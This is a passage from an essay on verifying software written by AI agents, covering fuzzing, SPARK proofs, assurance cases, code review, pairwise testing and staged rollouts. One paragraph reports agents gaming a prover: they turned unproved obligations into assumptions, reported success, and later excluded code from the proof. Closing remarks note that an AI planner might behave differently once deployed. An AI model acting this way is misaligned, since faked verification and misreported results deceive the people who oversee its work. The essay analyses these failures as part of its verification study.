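For their main measurement, Shafique and colleagues used fuzz testing, which feeds a program large amounts of random input and looks for crashes and hangs. The AI-written programs were usually as reliable as the human-written ones and often more so, with fewer memory errors but more infinite loops. This does not conflict with the story of make, because an option that does nothing neither crashes nor hangs, so fuzzing will not expose it.

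The payments company could look for its own equivalent of the kernel. If it has been renting a payment service, it can replay a month of real orders through its new system, using a simulated bank connection, and compare the two ledgers line by line. The comparison would expose a wrong currency conversion or a missing type of refund within hours. It would expose the double charge only if the replay also reproduced the bank's delays, which the old ledger may not record.

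### Proof, and the property nobody wrote down

A proof covers every case, while a test covers only the cases it runs. Proof was the better way to check the Fermat theorem as a whole, because the goal fits on one line. For software, somebody has to write an equivalent statement of what the program should do.

In *The Prover Is the Judge*, Tobias Philipp (2026) of the German security company secunet describes how agents wrote security software in SPARK, a version of the Ada language designed for proof. The agents also wrote contracts for each procedure. The tool GNATprove turned these into 49,280 statements to prove, known as proof obligations, and all of them were proved. The software has 77,700 lines and includes encryption routines, several network protocols and a chat program.

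GNATprove showed that some routines with simple mathematics, such as hash functions, compute the right result. For every network protocol, it showed only that the code never makes errors such as reading past the end of an array, and none of the protocols has been proved to work as a whole.

Philipp's clearest example of the difference is SSH, a protocol for logging in to a remote computer securely. The two computers agree on a secret K and on a value H that summarizes their opening exchange. Each then computes its encryption keys by applying a hash function to several fields in a fixed order. With X for a letter that says which key is being made, the standard requires

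HASH(K, H, X, session identifier),

and the agent's code computed

HASH(K, X, H, session identifier).

All 1,190 obligations for the SSH module passed, because none of them concerned the order of the fields. The opening exchange with OpenSSH, the most widely used implementation, also succeeded, since it depends on H but not on the derived keys. The first encrypted message then failed.

If both computers had been running the agent's code, the failure would not have occurred, because both would have made the same mistake and obtained the same keys. It would also have been possible to prove that the two sides always agree on their keys, which sounds like a reasonable specification of the whole, and the proof would have missed the fault. The only ways to find the fault were to compare the formula with the standard or to test the code against a program that somebody else had written.

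Something similar would happen if the payments company tried to prove that no customer pays twice. It could state that the bank never takes more for an order than the order's price. If the proof assumes that the bank may reply late and carries out every request it receives, the attempt fails and exposes the ticket that repeats a charge after five seconds. The company fixes this by sending the order number with every request, and adds the assumption that the bank accepts at most one charge for each order number. The proof then succeeds, but a proof about the company's own code cannot establish how the bank behaves. If the bank keeps order numbers for only a day, and an outage delays a repeated request until the next afternoon, the customer still pays twice.

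Proof used to be too expensive for most software, but judging by Philipp's figures, agents seem to be changing this. Three of the modules together took about 16 hours of human supervision and 150 euros of model usage. One of them took six hours of supervision, while a junior developer had needed about six weeks for comparable work. Philipp calls the comparison illustrative, and it is a single case. The full set of proofs takes hours to run.

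The agents also found ways around the prover. One agent could not prove some obligations, so it marked them as assumptions, which GNATprove accepts without proof, and reported success. Human review caught this. After Philipp prohibited it, agents excluded pieces of code from the proof instead. Excluding code is sometimes legitimate, so only a person can judge whether an exclusion is acceptable. Anyone who relies on a proof therefore has to check what it does not cover. This one did not cover how long the code takes to run, which can leak a secret key, or whether the compiler translated the code faithfully.

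### A written argument with its joints exposed

Often no single test or theorem can settle whether the whole is good enough. Engineers in some safety-critical industries then write a safety case, also called an assurance case. In *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026) say a safety case consists of claims about what must hold for the system to be acceptable, evidence people have observed, and an argument for why that evidence supports the claims. They worry most about safety cases that have claims and evidence but whose argument nobody has examined, because these look complete.

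Assurance 2.0, the method of Rushby and Bloomfield, addresses this directly. Whenever an author splits a claim into subclaims, she must also give a justification that the subclaims together entail the parent claim. The payments company's case might contain these lines:

- Claim: no customer pays twice for one order.
- Subclaim 1: the checkout page sends one charge request per order.
- Subclaim 2: the bank module passes on each request once.
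- Justification: the two subclaims entail the claim, because every charge request starts at the checkout page and the bank takes the money once for each request.

Without the last line, a reviewer would probably check the two subclaims, find them true and approve. The last line gives him another claim to test. He can search the code for everything that sends a charge request and find the ticket that repeats a request when the bank is slow. The justification is false, so the case fails even though both subclaims are true. Factored cognition usually leaves recombination to the judgment of whoever is at the top of the tree, but the rule turns it into a statement that a second person can check.

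The same rule would help with the ten favorable studies of an AI model. To get from "the model passed ten tests" to "the model is safe", the author would have to write that the model behaves in tests as it does in real use. The assumption shared by all ten papers would then be stated on one line instead of left implicit in each. This narrows the reviewer's search, but the reviewer can still approve a false assumption, and an author cannot write down an assumption they have not thought of.

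The method needs people who understand the entire system and have time to write about it and keep the text current. If agents add dozens of changes a day, any of them may make the sentence "every charge request starts at the checkout page" false. The company can turn this sentence into an automatic rule that rejects any code outside the checkout that contacts the bank. Checking each change then enforces a constraint on the whole system, much as the rule about locking accounts in ascending order prevented deadlock. Sentences that no program can test will go out of date. Of the 262 papers that Mirto and colleagues surveyed, only 14 were mainly about how such evidence holds up over time.

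Safety cases have less evidence behind them than test suites do. Richard and colleagues reviewed 240 documented testing practices and concluded that the record does not support broad claims about how AI agents will behave in military command systems. They think narrower claims, such as one limited to a defined set of missions, could be supported if the methods mature. This is a judgment about what arguments can support, not a measure of how often safety cases have prevented accidents. Another limitation is that the review concerns agents that are themselves the product, and their behavior may change in use, whereas a payments service written by agents stays the same until somebody changes it.

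### Reading the whole

A competent engineer who read the entire payments service might notice the double charge, the bare currency amounts and much else that nobody had thought to test, but her time is limited. At 400 lines an hour, she would need about 2,500 hours, or 63 working weeks, to read the 1,009,272 lines that agents added in 11 days in the Bun port. At their fastest, the agents wrote 1,300 lines a minute, and she would need almost five weeks to read an hour's output at that rate.

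Sumner therefore read much of the Rust beside the original Zig, but not all of it, and otherwise checked that the AI reviewers were catching the differences. Each reviewer saw a change without the author's reasoning and was told to assume the change was wrong. One of them caught code that compiled and looked plausible, but that passed a block of memory to another library and freed it before the library had finished using it.

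Reviews of that sort cover one change at a time. Shafique and colleagues' auditors came closer to reviewing a whole program, because each had access to the full source, the manual and the design documents. They were good at finding local defects. In the network program tnftp, for example, an auditor realized that a malicious server could send text that the user's terminal would interpret as commands. They were less reliable at judging whether a program was complete, as in the case of make. This may be partly because a missing feature leaves no suspicious line for a reader to notice.

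The auditors also disagreed with one another. One concluded that grep should reject a negative limit on the number of matching lines, and an agent changed the code. The next auditor reread the manual, found that a negative number means no limit, and had the change reversed. In the less program, one audit found a place where the code failed to close a file, the next found three more, and a later one found the last. Another round takes few resources and usually helps, but 20 rounds by copies of one model give much less assurance than 20 independent reviews would.

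Less is known about how well AI reviewers judge design. In the Wisconsin study, a separate critic examined each program's design documents before anyone wrote code, and Shafique and colleagues found that the designs rarely needed major revision. But the running time of the resulting version of ptx, which builds indexes, grows with the square of the input, so a file ten times as long takes a hundred times as long to process. The human-written version takes only ten times as long. In tnftp, however, the agents divided the program more cleanly than its human authors had.

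People do notice such things when they look. Philipp's agents had copied the logic of one encryption scheme for each of its variants instead of writing it once. The prover accepted every copy, and only a person reading the code caught the duplication. Human reviewers also catch mistakes about what to build, such as a feature no customer wants, which an auditor with only the manual cannot. The company should therefore have its engineer read the few hundred lines that everything else depends on, like the format for storing amounts, and let agents read the rest.

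### How interaction tests multiply

Running the assembled service would replace most of this reading if the company could run it in every relevant situation. But the number of situations grows much faster than the number of parts. A service with n parts has n(n − 1)/2 pairs that might interfere, so doubling the parts roughly quadruples the pairs. It also has 2^n − n − 1 groups of two or more parts, which is over a million for 20 parts. The order of events matters too. Ten events in one purchase can arrive in 3,628,800 orders, and trying them all at one test a second would take six weeks.

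Testers need fewer tests than there are pairs, because a single test covers many pairs at once. Suppose a customer can pay in euros or yen, by card or bank transfer, and on a phone or a computer. There are eight combinations, but four tests are enough to try every pair of choices together.

| Test | Currency | Method | Device |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Euros | Card | Phone |
| 2 | Euros | Transfer | Computer |
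| 3 | Yen | Card | Computer |
| 4 | Yen | Transfer | Phone |

The saving in tests grows with the number of settings. For 200 settings with two values each, 11 well-chosen tests can cover every combination of two settings' values. This strongly supports the optimists, but the 11 tests will not cover every combination of three, and they may miss a fault that depends on the order of events. Each test must also check for the right symptom, such as an outdated price after a bulk update.

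Modular design reduces the number of interactions between parts. Two hundred parts form 19,900 pairs. If the company groups them into 20 modules of ten, and the modules affect each other only through their interfaces, there are 900 pairs of parts within modules and 190 pairs of modules. The total is 1,090 interactions, about one eighteenth as many. If each module communicates with only three others, only 30 of the 190 pairs of modules interact.

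The calculation assumes that modules interact only through their interfaces. Modules that share a processor, a database or a bank account can interfere without calling one another, as happened when the nightly reports delayed the refunds. Giving each module a fixed share of the processor prevents interference through the processor, so there is no need to test for it. The payments company therefore has a reason to care about architecture even if messy code never hinders its agents, because a cleanly divided system takes less work to check as a whole.

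### Releasing to a few users first

A company can check the whole further by first releasing a version to 1% of its customers, who will produce combinations that no tester imagined.

Bun was released this way. Volunteers could install a preview during the more than three months between the merge on 14 May and the first official release. One of them, the database company Prisma, tested the preview on two faults that had affected its own service. A test that had exceeded 900 MB of memory after about 96 rounds on the old version stayed near 118 MB for 4,096 rounds on the new one, and database connections that used to lock up now recovered. Anthropic also put the Rust version into Claude Code from 17 June, so some people tested the port without knowing it. Sumner writes that barely anyone noticed. Willison confirmed the change on his own computer by searching the installed program for its Bun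 version number, and found one that had not yet been released.

A trial without incidents is stronger evidence when it covers more purchases. If a fault affects a proportion p of purchases, the chance that n purchases all avoid it is roughly e^(−np), which falls to 5% when np is about 3. To be fairly confident that a fault affects fewer than one in 10,000 purchases, the company needs about 30,000 purchases without an incident. The table assumes 100,000 purchases a day.

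| Fault rate to rule out | Clean purchases needed | Time with 1% of customers | Time with all customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 3 days | 43 minutes |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 30 days | 7 hours |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 3 million | 8 years | 30 days |

A staged release is therefore good at finding common faults while few people are exposed, but nearly useless for finding rare ones. The figures also hold only if somebody would recognize the fault. The company would notice a double charge if it compared its orders with the bank's statement every night, but a slow leak of private data might not appear in any report. The 1% must also resemble everyone else, because a trial with European customers would not reveal that the service prints yen incorrectly.

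### Three kinds of whole

Some projects can be checked as a whole at reasonable cost before anyone depends on them. The Bun port, the agents' make and the Fermat proof are examples. For each, someone could say in advance what the whole had to do, and a machine could test it in hours or days. The standard came from the existing test suite, the kernel and the one-line theorem, none of which the builders had written. Much of the payments service could join this group if the company pays for a separate test suite and a replay of old orders. The objection that passing subtasks do not validate the whole is correct for such projects but fairly harmless, since it only means the company has to buy a check of the whole.

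Other wholes can be judged only through use. People learn whether an architecture is good by changing the system for years, and the experiment that compared maintenance on agents' and developers' code covered only two further changes. They learn whether the service was worth building from what it earns. Rare faults also appear only in use, because it takes a large number of real purchases to produce them. The company can still learn what it needs if each mistake is small and reversible. It should then spend more on noticing and undoing mistakes, through nightly comparisons, quick withdrawal of bad versions and a fund for refunds, than on trying to predict them.

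Some systems are too dangerous to check by using them. Three million clean trials can rule out a failure rate of one in a million, but nobody can run them if one failure would release a cloud of chemicals or start a war. Aviation handles this partly by working down from hazards, certifying whole aircraft before they carry passengers, and drawing on decades of experience with similar designs. An AI agent with new abilities has no such record, and the overall safety assessment before its release is the clearest case of research whose outcome is unsafe to observe. Proof, safety cases and review are still available, but each covers only the properties that somebody thought to write down or look for. Richard and colleagues suggest managing the remaining uncertainties through governance, by giving each one an owner and setting conditions under which permission to use the system expires.

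A project can also move from one group to another. If the payments service can pay out at most 10,000 euros an hour without human approval, the company can survive the service's worst fault, and a trial with real customers becomes reasonable. A military command could run an AI planner beside its human staff for a year and compare their plans without carrying out the planner's. That would expose ordinary errors safely, but it would reveal much less about a planner that behaves differently once its plans take effect.
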